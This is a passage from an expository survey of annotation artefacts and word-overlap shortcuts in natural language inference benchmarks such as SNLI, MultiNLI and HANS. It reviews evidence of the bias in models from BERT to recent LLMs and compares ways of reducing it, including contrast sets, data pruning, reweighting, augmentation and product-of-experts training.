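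However, the gap may come only partly from artefacts. Some hard examples may be difficult for any reader, such as a hypothesis on the border between neutral and entailed. Others may have the wrong label. A wrong label usually doesn't match the clues in the hypothesis, so mislabelled examples tend to end up in the hard group.

Label errors alone could make a model score lower on the hard examples than on the easy ones. Suppose a random 5% of SNLI's test labels were wrong, and that the wrong labels and the classifier's mistakes were spread evenly over the other two labels. By a rough calculation, about 13% of the hard examples would then be mislabelled, compared with 1% of the easy ones. A perfect model would score 87% on the hard examples and 99% on the easy ones, a gap of 12 points, even though it used no shortcut.

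The 5% is an assumption, and Gururangan and colleagues did not check how many hard examples had wrong labels. But Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, acknowledge that SNLI contains noisy examples, especially among those that go against its usual patterns. An auditor can have several people relabel a sample from each group without seeing the original labels. If they, like the model, disagree more often with the labels of the hard examples, part of the gap comes from the data.

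Hard examples also contain artefacts. If the classifier correctly labels every contradiction that contains "no", the hard group keeps only the neutral and entailed examples with that word. "No" still predicts the label in that group, but as evidence against contradiction.

### HANS and word overlap

McCoy and colleagues instead built a new test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It tests whether models rely on word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. Models trained on MultiNLI often treat high overlap as a sign of entailment. In HANS, every word of every hypothesis comes from the premise, but only half of the hypotheses are entailed.

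The test covers three versions of the shortcut, each more specific than the one before. The last two columns show how often BERT was right after training on MultiNLI.

| The model assumes that a premise entails | Example where this fails | Entailed pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
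| any unbroken sequence of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. Three older networks, including DAM and ESIM, scored between 1% and 11% on the pairs in the last column. BERT predicted entailment for nearly every pair in HANS, which gave it an average of about 55%, close to the score expected from guessing. An auditor should therefore report the entailment and non-entailment halves of HANS separately.

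McCoy and colleagues generated the pairs from 30 templates, with 1,000 pairs from each. They chose nouns and verbs that made sense in any combination, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was implausible. They used only verbs that appear in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data. HANS doesn't separate neutral pairs from contradictions, so if a model gave either label, its answer counted as "not entailed".

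The sentences are hard for people too. Crowd workers who had passed control questions averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so difficulty alone probably wouldn't produce errors as lopsided as BERT's.

BERT did not always follow the shortcut. It was right about half the time when the hypothesis repeated a clause that followed a word such as "if" or "unless" in the premise. It was never right when the subject and object were swapped, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Earlier research had found that the same version of BERT could match verbs to their subjects. McCoy and colleagues therefore think it probably had the grammatical information but had not learned from MultiNLI to use it for inference.

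A HANS score does not estimate how often a model will fail in ordinary use. The sentences in HANS are short and artificial, and half of the pairs break a pattern that real text may rarely break. Scores also vary between training runs. Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI three times and got an average accuracy of 29% on the non-entailment pairs, with a standard deviation of almost 5 points.

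### The opposite bias when few words match

Rajaee and colleagues also examined the rest of the range. They grouped all of SNLI by word overlap and tested models that they had trained on MultiNLI, treating neutral pairs and contradictions as one label. RoBERTa here is the smaller of its two usual versions. Five of their seven groups were:

| Share of hypothesis words found in the premise | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
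|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| at least 80%, but not all | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| under 20%, but not none | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| none | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

The bias towards entailment is extreme when every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise, but it mostly disappears once the hypothesis contains a new word. RoBERTa's two accuracies then differ by only about three points. The shortcut that HANS exposes therefore does little harm on most SNLI pairs, even those with high overlap.

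When a hypothesis has few words in common with its premise, the models too often predict that it is not entailed. Testing on HANS cannot reveal this error, because every word in its hypotheses also appears in the premises. An auditor who used only HANS could conclude that a model had no word-overlap bias even though it still rejected correct paraphrases.

The evidence for this opposite bias is less clean than the evidence from HANS, because low-overlap pairs that are entailed may simply be harder than those that are not. In one entailed pair, the premise has young people playing poker at a table, and the hypothesis has "Youthful Human beings" gathered around "a flat surface". A model has to recognise several paraphrases to get this right, while a low-overlap pair that is not entailed often describes an unrelated scene. To separate the two explanations, an auditor could replace words in entailed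 hypotheses with synonyms that the model handles correctly in other sentences, and check whether the model becomes more likely to reject the hypotheses as overlap falls.

### Contrast sets

HANS tests one shortcut that its makers already suspected, but researchers can build a contrast set without guessing the shortcut first. They change test examples slightly, usually so that the correct label changes. Most of the original wording stays, along with any artefacts in it, so a model that relies on those artefacts will tend to repeat its original answer.

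In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made contrast sets for ten datasets. In one dataset, a sentence describes two dogs of similar colour face to face in a photograph. Changing "two" to "three", or "dogs" to "cats", makes the sentence false. In another dataset, an astronaut followed a normal career "once she was picked" by NASA. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of the two events. Models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%.

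"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" recommends that the people who made a dataset also write its contrast set, because they know best what the dataset should test. For many of the datasets in the paper, about a week of one person's work produced roughly 1,000 examples. The paper advises against choosing edits to test examples by whether a particular model fails on them, since the resulting test would reflect that model's quirks.

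Gardner and colleagues also measure consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every example right. Consistency is stricter than accuracy. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of four examples right, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only 66% of the time, so the drop from 90% to 66% would not be evidence of a shortcut.

A low score on a contrast set is good evidence of a weakness if the new labels are correct. A high score is weaker evidence that a model can do the task, because the people who make the set cannot try every possible edit. An edited example may also be harder than the original, as with the premises that Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote.

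Wrong labels are a particular risk when a program makes the edits. Petrov (2025), in *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding*, used a program to create 14,363 contrast examples from SNLI. ELECTRA-small, a pretrained model with 14 million parameters, scored 89.8% on SNLI's test set and 74.9% on the contrast set. But in one contrast example, the premise describes friends hiking up "a rocky mountain trail", the hypothesis places them on "a forest trail", and the label is contradiction. A mountain trail can run through a forest, so neutral seems the better label, and the model may have been marked wrong for some reasonable answers. Gardner and colleagues had warned that changing a label automatically often requires a program that can already do the task.

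### Transfer to another dataset

An auditor can also train a model on one dataset and test it on another. This uses existing examples and may expose shortcuts that nobody has thought of, but only if the second dataset lacks them.

MultiNLI's two test sets show how testing a model on new genres can miss its reliance on annotation artefacts. DIIN scored 77.0% on the genres it had trained on and 76.5% on different ones, so it coped well with new subjects and styles. But crowd workers had written the hypotheses in both sets under the same instructions, and the gap between DIIN's scores on easy and hard examples was over 22 points even in the unfamiliar genres.

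WANLI differs more from MultiNLI. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote its examples, and crowd workers then reviewed them. Quality tests suggest that WANLI contains fewer artefacts than MultiNLI. In Rajaee and colleagues' experiments, BERT's accuracy fell from 84.2% on MultiNLI to 56.9% on WANLI, and RoBERTa's from 87.2% to 59.7%.

Those drops of more than 27 points combine several effects. WANLI's examples may be harder, its reviewers may have drawn the line between labels differently, and GPT-3 writes differently from crowd workers. Training a model of the same type on part of WANLI and testing it on the rest would give a useful comparison. If that model also scored about 60%, WANLI's difficulty would explain most of the drop. If it scored 85%, difficulty could not explain the drop, although the new model could have learned WANLI's own artefacts.

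Different tests can also rank models differently, so a single test can be a poor basis for choosing between them. Rajaee and colleagues tried two ways of making BERT less biased. One version scored 73.8% on HANS and 59.0% on WANLI, while the other scored 66.9% and 71.6%.

Sometimes the shortcut works in practice as well as on the test. A model that classifies film reviews using ratings in the text, such as "3/10", will do well on new reviews from the same website as long as reviewers keep adding ratings. Its test score still overstates its ability to interpret criticism, but its users may not notice unless they apply it to newspaper reviews without ratings. The test data should therefore include text similar to what the model will be used on, as well as text designed to make it fail.

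### Larger models and longer training

Most of the results so far come from small models fine-tuned on one dataset. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) tested whether model size and training time matter. They fine-tuned two sizes of BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI, six times each, and reported the median scores after one pass through the data and after six. They used only the part of HANS that tests the first version of the shortcut. The last column is the average of the two HANS scores.

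| Model | Passes | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | HANS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 50% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 53% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 59% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 75% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 55% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 87% |
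| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 91% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 96% |

After one pass over the training data, the two sizes of RoBERTa differ in accuracy by about 2 points on MultiNLI but by 72 points on HANS pairs whose premise does not entail the hypothesis. Testing only on MultiNLI would have revealed almost none of this difference.

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by subtracting the second HANS score from the first. By that measure BERT-base improves with training, as the difference falls from 93.7 points to 18.5. But its average barely rises above 50%, because it gains on one half of the test about as much as it loses on the other. It largely stopped assuming that overlap meant entailment, but it didn't learn to tell the two kinds of pair apart. The other three models got better at distinguishing them.

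Longer training doesn't always help. Rajaee and colleagues compared 3 passes with 20, using the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa and all of HANS. Accuracy on pairs that were not entailed rose only from 29.3% to 32.6% for BERT and stayed at 48.2% for RoBERTa. Most of the benefit may come in the first few passes, or longer training may help more on the part of HANS that Bandel and colleagues used.

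Size also helped much less on PAWS, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing. It contains pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". RoBERTa-large had nearly solved another test of word overlap, but after six training passes through a set of duplicate questions, it was right on 94.8% of the PAWS pairs with the same meaning and only 23.9% of those with different meanings. ELECTRA-large, the best model, reached 42.0% on the pairs with different meanings.

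Part of the advantage of larger models may come from pretraining. Bandel and colleagues measured how well pretrained models predicted words in 3,000 new sentences. The larger models did only slightly better on common kinds of sentence, but noticeably better on unusual ones. Bandel and colleagues suggest that being better at unusual sentences helps a model learn from the few training pairs that break a pattern. The experiment doesn't test that link directly, since the larger models differ in other ways too.

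Rajaee and colleagues tested whether pretraining causes the overlap bias. They had BERT, without fine-tuning, fill a gap between the two sentences of each NLI pair with "yes", "maybe" or "no". It was right on 57.5% of the entailed pairs in HANS and 53.1% of the non-entailed pairs, so it had little bias. After training on only 32 examples, it was right on 98.3% and 3.3% respectively.

They conclude that fine-tuning causes the bias. Fine-tuning clearly triggered it here, but BERT scored only 42% on MultiNLI before fine-tuning, not far above guessing, so it had little opportunity to show a bias earlier. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about prompting a modern language model that can do NLI without further training.

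### Current language models

Large language models still show word-overlap bias. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports HANS scores for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from 2024 with about eight billion parameters. The model was right on 98.9% of the entailed pairs but 42.3% of the non-entailed pairs. It also scored about 92% on what appear to be MultiNLI's two evaluation sets, which suggests that the researchers had trained it on the task rather than only prompting it.

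RoBERTa-large, a far smaller model, scored 92.4% on the corresponding pairs in one part of HANS. The comparison is loose because the Llama result covers all three parts, but it is a reason not to assume that a larger or newer model will be less biased, because training may matter more than size or age.

Two papers also found the bias after fine-tuning. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), fine-tuned models predicted entailment for 94.7% of HANS. Half the pairs are not entailed, so the models were right on at most about 11% of that half. Models trained only on graphs of who does what to whom in each sentence predicted entailment even more often, for 98.3% of the pairs. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, after ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples, language models often gave the correct answer a low probability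 on HANS pairs that were not entailed.

Prompting a model instead of fine-tuning it on a dataset should reduce its exposure to that dataset's artefacts. Chandak and colleagues' results with multiple-choice questions fit this, since Qwen3-4B was much less able to answer from the options alone when prompted than when fine-tuned. But a prompted model can still have learned shortcuts in pretraining.

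In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models 648 pairs of sentences to complete. Each pair had a sentence with "not", such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and the same sentence without it. The researchers checked whether the model gave the correct word a higher probability than the word that would fit the other version.

| Model | Correct without negation | Correct with negation |
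|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% |

Guessing between the two words would be right 50% of the time. Yet adding the negation moved the probabilities in the right direction at least 95% of the time, so the models did process it. The change was often too small to overcome the association between words such as "amphibian" and "frog".

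Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to the later layers of attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens. When they stopped those layers from using most of the earlier tokens, accuracy with negation rose to 64–69%. They used the same sentences to choose the best starting layer for each model, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new ones. They also found that the shortcut developed during pretraining.

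This failure differs from the one in SNLI and MultiNLI, where a fine-tuned model may give "not" too much weight and predict contradiction whenever the word appears. The sentence-completion models gave it too little weight. Zhou and colleagues did not test NLI, so their results don't show whether the same models would also give "not" too much weight in that task. An auditor needs to test for both failures, for example with entailed hypotheses that contain "not" and contradictions that depend on it.

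Word overlap also affects how models represent text. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shared many of the original's words but meant something else. Each layer of a model turns a text into a list of numbers. The researchers counted a success when the lists for the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the list for the distractor.

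Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 confused shared words with shared meaning at every depth, although less in the later layers, both before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of the network but improved the later layers. Two models built to compare meanings were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person or thing, but did much worse when only a colour, a size or the relation between two objects had changed.

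These failures can affect tools that compare texts. BERTScore uses a model's representations to grade summaries. Rizwan and colleagues tested it on genuine summaries and on distractors with many matching words, and it graded the distractor at least as highly as the genuine summary in 64% of cases. The figure was 20% for BARTScore, which instead uses the probability a model gives to the text. A language model wrote the distractors to be misleading, so these rates don't measure how often the tools fail on ordinary summaries.

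A model can also represent two sentences as similar and still correctly answer a question about their difference. Rizwan and colleagues' results are therefore evidence that overlap still confuses the models, but not that the models would fail HANS.

The Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in these experiments are open-weight models from 2025 or earlier. The strongest systems of late 2026 are far more capable and may handle simple negation and reordered sentences much better. But RoBERTa-large did well on HANS and badly on PAWS, so a good result on one of these tests would not show that a model does well on the others.

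## Reducing artefacts in the data and in training

Dataset makers can reduce artefacts while people are writing the examples, after collecting them, or while a model trains on them. Acting early is appealing because later repairs start with sentences that already contain the artefacts.

### Constraining the writers

Han, Kim and Oh (2020), in *Reducing Annotation Artifacts in Crowdsourcing Datasets for Natural Language Processing*, tried to break workers' habits by controlling one word in each sentence. Fifteen people on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote hypotheses under instructions much like SNLI's, one per label for each of 15 premises. Another 15 people did the same task but had to include a given word in each sentence. The researchers picked words that the first group had rarely used with that label, as measured by PMI. The paper's abstract instead describes the rule as a ban on give-away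 words.

The researchers measured the artefacts by how far a hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy exceeded that of random guessing. This excess fell by about half, from 18.9 percentage points to 9.7. The rule also slowed the work. Writing all 45 sentences took 24 minutes on average without it and 53 minutes with it, about 40 extra seconds per sentence. Four of the 15 workers commented that using the word sometimes felt impossible.

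A third group, which could choose one of five words, needed only about 20 extra seconds per sentence, and the excess was 11.1 points. The abstract reports the 9.2-point reduction alongside 19.7 extra seconds, but that time matches the five-word version, which had a 7.9-point reduction.

Some artefacts remained despite the rule. A classifier trained on the first group's sentences still beat guessing by 7.6 points on the second group's, perhaps because workers can fit a required word into a familiar template. The study was also small, with at most 675 sentences per group. Its significance test compared 100 test runs on each group's data, so it can't show that other workers would respond the same way. A larger project would have to keep changing the required words, since a word that every contradiction had to contain would itself become an artefact.

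### Deleting examples

Suppose "no" occurs in 80 contradictions, 10 neutral hypotheses and 10 entailed ones, so that it predicts contradiction. Deleting all 80 contradictions to remove this artefact would turn "no" into evidence against contradiction, as can happen in SNLI's hard examples. A model that learned this new pattern would score higher on a test set filtered in the same way.

An auditor would have to keep only 10 of the 80 contradictions to make the word uninformative. Balancing a word this way is hard when exceptions are rare. SNLI's training data has 2,368 contradictions with "nobody" but only 13 exceptions, so an auditor could keep six or seven of the contradictions. That would leave about 20 examples, which is hardly enough for a model to learn what "nobody" means.

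Audit-Prune, a program by Namjoo and colleagues, reduces the risk of overshooting by measuring the pattern again after every deletion. It works on benchmarks that pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, and it uses the six surface features from their audit of TruthfulQA:

1. Fit a logistic regression that separates correct from incorrect answers. This gives each feature a weight.
2. For each pair, subtract the incorrect answer's features from the correct answer's, and express each difference in standard deviations.
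3. Score the pair. If a feature's difference points the same way as the average difference in the dataset, multiply its size by the size of the feature's weight and add the result to the score. If it points the other way, add nothing.
4. Delete the pair with the highest score and repeat the first three steps on the rest.
5. Stop when the classifier's AUC on held-out pairs has fallen to a chosen target.
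6. Go back through the deleted pairs and restore any that don't push the AUC above the target.

Suppose correct answers tend to contain more negations than incorrect ones, and the negation count has a weight of 0.8. A pair whose correct answer has 1.5 standard deviations more negation than its incorrect answer scores 1.2 for that feature. A pair whose correct answer has less negation scores 0 for it, so that pair is more likely to stay in the dataset, where it helps offset the pattern in the other pairs.

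With a target AUC of 0.53, the program reduced TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476 and the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528. The surface classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%. The program rescored the pairs after each deletion. When the researchers instead scored the pairs only once and deleted them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583, however many pairs they removed.

A pruned benchmark would be less useful if it ranked models in an arbitrary order. Namjoo and colleagues compared the rankings of 14 open-weight models on the full and pruned sets and found a Spearman correlation of 0.915, where 1 means an identical order. Random subsets of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915. Pruning therefore mostly preserves the rankings, and much of the change could come from having fewer questions. Some change would be welcome if the surface pattern had helped some models more than others.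 The 14 models range from a small version of GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-14B, so the result may not hold for the strongest current systems.

The smaller test is less precise. For a model that gets about half the questions right, the 95% margin of error grows from 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points.

Namjoo and colleagues also checked whether the deletions helped classifiers trained on TruthfulQA. They had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the surface features of a true one, such as an opening negation. They trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models. For five of the nine models, the classifier did significantly better on the new pairs when trained on the pruned set than on the full one. With Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 45.0%. Training on random subsets the size of the pruned set gave 24.2%, so the smaller size can't explain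 the gain. But 45.0% is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the classifier probably still followed the misleading cues to some extent. On 131 ordinary pairs, pruning made no significant difference for any of the nine models.

AFLite, an older filtering method, deletes the examples that a group of simple classifiers can predict most easily from a language model's representations. When Namjoo and colleagues used it to cut TruthfulQA to 476 pairs, the six features still gave an AUC of 0.603. As they note, the difference from Audit-Prune is unsurprising, because only Audit-Prune targets those features. AFLite may have removed other leaks that this comparison could not detect.

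### Reweighting, and why balancing words is not enough

Reweighting keeps all the examples but makes some count more than others in training. Serrano and colleagues used it to test whether balancing the words in a dataset would remove the bias from a model. They used an optimisation program to set a weight for each SNLI example so that each of 3,866 words would be spread as evenly as possible across the three labels. They did the same for three other datasets.

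The table shows how far, on average, the label shares of a word or phrase are from an even split, in percentage points. For two-word phrases, the researchers used a random sample of 200 from each dataset where reweighting had succeeded.

| Dataset | Words, before | Words, after | Two-word phrases, before | Two-word phrases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| QNLI | 4.2 | 1.2 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
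| QQP | 15.4 | 4.7 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| MultiNLI | 2.2 | 8.4 | | |

The method failed on MultiNLI, where the words were already close to balanced. On the other three datasets, it made the words more balanced but the phrases less balanced. This may be because some sentences need very large weights. To balance "nobody" alone, each of the 13 exceptions would need about 364 times the weight of each contradiction. Every phrase in those 13 sentences would then appear to be strong evidence for its sentence's label.

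Serrano and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the reweighted data and repeated their test of whether a model is more accurate when give-away words appear with their usual labels. The evidence of bias weakened for SNLI but was still very strong, with p-values around 10⁻¹⁴, and it also remained strong for QQP. The test no longer detected bias for QNLI, where the evidence had been weak to begin with. Networks trained without pretraining still showed strong bias on all three datasets, so pretraining can't be the only source.

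One explanation is that a model can pick up the old association through the phrases. Serrano and colleagues suggest two more: the exceptions may be of lower quality, and giving a few sentences more weight doesn't make them more varied. However, the SNLI result doesn't cleanly test balanced words, because the average gap only fell from 5.7 to 4.0 points. The researchers also report p-values rather than the size of the bias, so their results don't show how much reweighting helped.

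Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing can't fully succeed even in principle. Word pairs can reveal the label when single words don't, so an auditor would have to balance pairs too, then longer combinations. But the combinations also carry the meaning. Suppose the right label is "yes" when exactly one of two words is present. Neither word alone predicts the label. To balance the combinations, the auditor would have to add each one again with the wrong label, and then no model could learn the task. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn.

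They don't know whether an intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and still leave enough to learn from. They prefer to give models more context and let them decline to answer when the context is insufficient. Their argument is a good reason not to expect a perfectly clean dataset, but it gives little reason to leave an artefact like "nobody" uncorrected, and they accept that partial balancing can improve generalisation.

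### Adding and rewriting examples

Dataset makers can add examples in which "nobody" appears with other labels, instead of deleting contradictions that contain the word. The choice of labels is crucial and easy to get wrong.

Noghabaei (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Negation Artifacts using Data Augmentation*, tried to improve how ELECTRA-small handles negation in SNLI by adding training examples. One set was written by hand. The other came from a program that inserted "not" into existing hypotheses and changed the label where necessary, for example from entailment to contradiction. Accuracy on validation examples containing "not" or "n't" rose from 78.2% to 85.6% with the hand-written examples and to 88.9% with the automatic ones. Accuracy on the whole validation set fell slightly, from 91.4% to 91.2% and 91.0% respectively.

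These results are doubtful for two reasons. All the added examples that Noghabaei shows are contradictions, so they would strengthen the link between "not" and that label. To weaken it, the added data would need pairs such as the premise "A man is standing still" with the entailed hypothesis "The man is not running". Accuracy also rose most for contradictions, though it rose under all three labels.

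The figures are also hard to reconcile. The examples with negation reportedly make up 36% of the validation set. If accuracy on them rose by 10.7 points and overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points, accuracy on the other 64% must have dropped by nearly 7 points. Noghabaei also added hand-written examples to the validation data, so the scores may not all describe the same set. Either way, the figures don't support the claim that the method left overall performance intact.

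In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Jaimes avoids the problem with labels by keeping the hypothesis and changing the premise. He first found the two-word phrases that best predicted each label in SNLI. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the premises of examples containing those phrases, with as few changes as possible, to make a different label correct. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", the new premise has the boys jumping on a trampoline inside. Jaimes kept a new example only if two language models both accepted it. Every hypothesis now appeared once with its old label and once with a new one, so the share of contradictions among examples with "nobody is" fell from 100% to 50%.

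Training ELECTRA-small further on these pairs alone cut its accuracy on SNLI from 89.4% to 84.1%. Jaimes therefore mixed in an equal number of ordinary SNLI examples, drawing a new sample for each pass through the data, and accuracy fell only to 88.4%. On 936 test examples made by the same process, the share of pairs in which the model got both versions right rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. Most of that gain follows from the rise in accuracy on individual examples, from 81.6% to 90.3%. If the two answers in a pair were independent, the model would get both right 67% of the time before and 82% after.

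The new examples have their own pattern because Jaimes turned contradictions into entailments and vice versa, but created no neutral pairs. A model can therefore still learn from "Nobody is" that the label is not neutral. Aiming for a third of the examples under each label would avoid this.

Petrov trained the same kind of model on a fifth of his contrast examples and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the test examples rose by about 16 points, to 90.7%, while accuracy on SNLI fell by only half a point. Most of the gain came from the first 1,500 examples or so, so the method needs little extra data. But the same program generated both the training and the test examples, and some of their labels were doubtful. The model may therefore have learned patterns specific to that program as well as better inference. Jaimes's test has the same weakness.

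HANS is a more independent check. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) reports that training on generated, debiased versions of MultiNLI raised accuracy on HANS by up to 13.3 points, and by 2.9 points for RoBERTa-large. However, Serrano and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Joshi and He that examples edited to remove one spurious correlation can strengthen others.

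### Product-of-experts training

Product-of-experts training leaves the data alone and changes what the model gains from the artefact. It uses two models. A biased model, such as a hypothesis-only classifier, learns the artefact first. The main model receives the whole input, and during its training the two models' predictions are combined. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) gives the formula

p′ = softmax(log p + log b)

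where p is the main model's probabilities for the labels, b is the biased model's, and p′ is the combined prediction. In other words, multiply the two probabilities for each label and rescale the results so that they add up to one. Training then adjusts the main model to make p′ more accurate. After training, the biased model is no longer needed, and the main model makes predictions alone.

The invented dataset shows how this works. A biased model that has learned the word "sleeping" gives contradiction a probability of 77%. The main model starts by giving each label a third, so the combined prediction at first equals the biased model's. An example raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of that label:

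| Correct label | Examples | Increase in ordinary training | Increase with the biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| contradiction | 60 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| entailment | 10 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| neutral | 8 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The main model therefore learns less from each typical example and more from each exception. Ordinary training would at first strengthen the link between "sleeping" and contradiction in proportion to the word's 34 excess contradictions. The combined prediction already accounts for all 60 contradictions, so there is no excess left to learn from. The main model can't lower its loss using the word alone, so it has to use the premise.

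This method is exact only if the biased model's probabilities are accurate. If the biased model gave contradiction a probability of 95%, that would imply 74 contradictions when the data contain 60, and the main model would learn to treat "sleeping" as evidence against contradiction.

The biased model also determines which artefact the method removes. A hypothesis-only classifier can learn the cue "nobody" but not word overlap, because it never receives the premise. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, therefore used a simple classifier with features such as the share of the hypothesis's words found in the premise. BERT trained with this method scored 67.9% on HANS and 83.0% on MultiNLI. In McCoy and colleagues' experiments, ordinary BERT averaged about 55% on HANS and 84% on MultiNLI, although the training also differed in other ways. Clark and colleagues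 found that results varied a lot between runs, and they knew in advance which shortcut HANS tests.

*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) uses a weak model as the biased one, so the shortcut doesn't have to be known beforehand. It found that a weak model trained on MultiNLI relied heavily on word overlap without being designed to. Combining it with the main model significantly improved results on HANS pairs that were not entailed, but slightly lowered accuracy on MultiNLI. Adding the ordinary loss back recovered some of that accuracy but lost some of the gain on HANS. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) uses several biased models instead of one.

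Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained ELECTRA-small with the help of a hypothesis-only model. The main model's agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%, while its accuracy on SNLI fell only from 89.30% to 89.10%.

The method gives each example a weight that falls as the hypothesis-only model becomes more confident, whether or not that model is right. An entailed hypothesis with "nobody" would count for less, because the hypothesis-only model would confidently predict contradiction. Despite the title, the method doesn't multiply the two models' predictions as true product-of-experts training would. Multiplying them would make the same example count for more, and a model needs such exceptions to unlearn the shortcut.

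The drop in agreement is also hard to interpret. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. The higher figure can't be right for this comparison, because models with accuracies of 89.1% and 57.7% must both be right on at least 46.8% of the test, and the reported agreement is only 45.00%. At 45.8%, the hypothesis-only model was far weaker than the one Jaimes trained with the same architecture, which scored 61.6%, so it probably missed many of SNLI's artefacts. But even a perfect model would agree with it 45.8% of the time, so agreement of 45.00% gives little sign that the main model's predictions still followed those of the hypothesis-only model.

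Mathew did not test the model on HANS, MultiNLI or any other established out-of-distribution dataset. Mathew reports gains of 1.6 to 3.3 points on home-made tests of negation, paraphrase, word overlap and numbers, each with 200 to 500 examples. On 150 SNLI examples with negation and high overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six examples. The graph comparing weighting strengths shows simulated results. The study is therefore weak evidence that the method improves generalisation.

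### Keeping the bias and testing against it

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, worry that filtering a dataset only hides its subtler artefacts, which makes it harder to tell whether a model can overcome them. They propose evaluating models the opposite way, by training them on the examples that follow the dataset's patterns and testing them on those that go against them.

They sorted the examples in three ways, one of which used a hypothesis-only model. The largest drops came from grouping examples that a trained model represented similarly. If most examples in a group were contradictions, the neutral and entailed ones counted as defying the pattern. Removing such examples from MultiNLI left 79% of the training data. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa-large. For the biased training set, the score on the ordinary test is an average over all three ways of sorting.

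| Training data | Ordinary MultiNLI test | MultiNLI examples that defy the pattern | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of MultiNLI | 90.4% | 71.9% | 56.5% |
| a random 79% | 90.3% | 71.9% | 55.7% |
| only examples that follow the pattern | 88.4% | 50.5% | 2.9% |

Without the exceptions, the model lost 2 points on the ordinary test but 21 on the examples that defy the pattern, and it failed almost completely on the HANS pairs. The random sample rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause. Some of the examples that defy the pattern may have wrong labels, as with SNLI's hard examples, but wrong labels would lower every score in that column, so they can't easily explain the drop.

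Reif and Schwartz then put some of the exceptions back. Restoring 20% of them recovered about half of the lost accuracy, but even restoring 70% did not recover all of it. Because a small share of the exceptions helps this much, there is good reason to keep them and to collect more.

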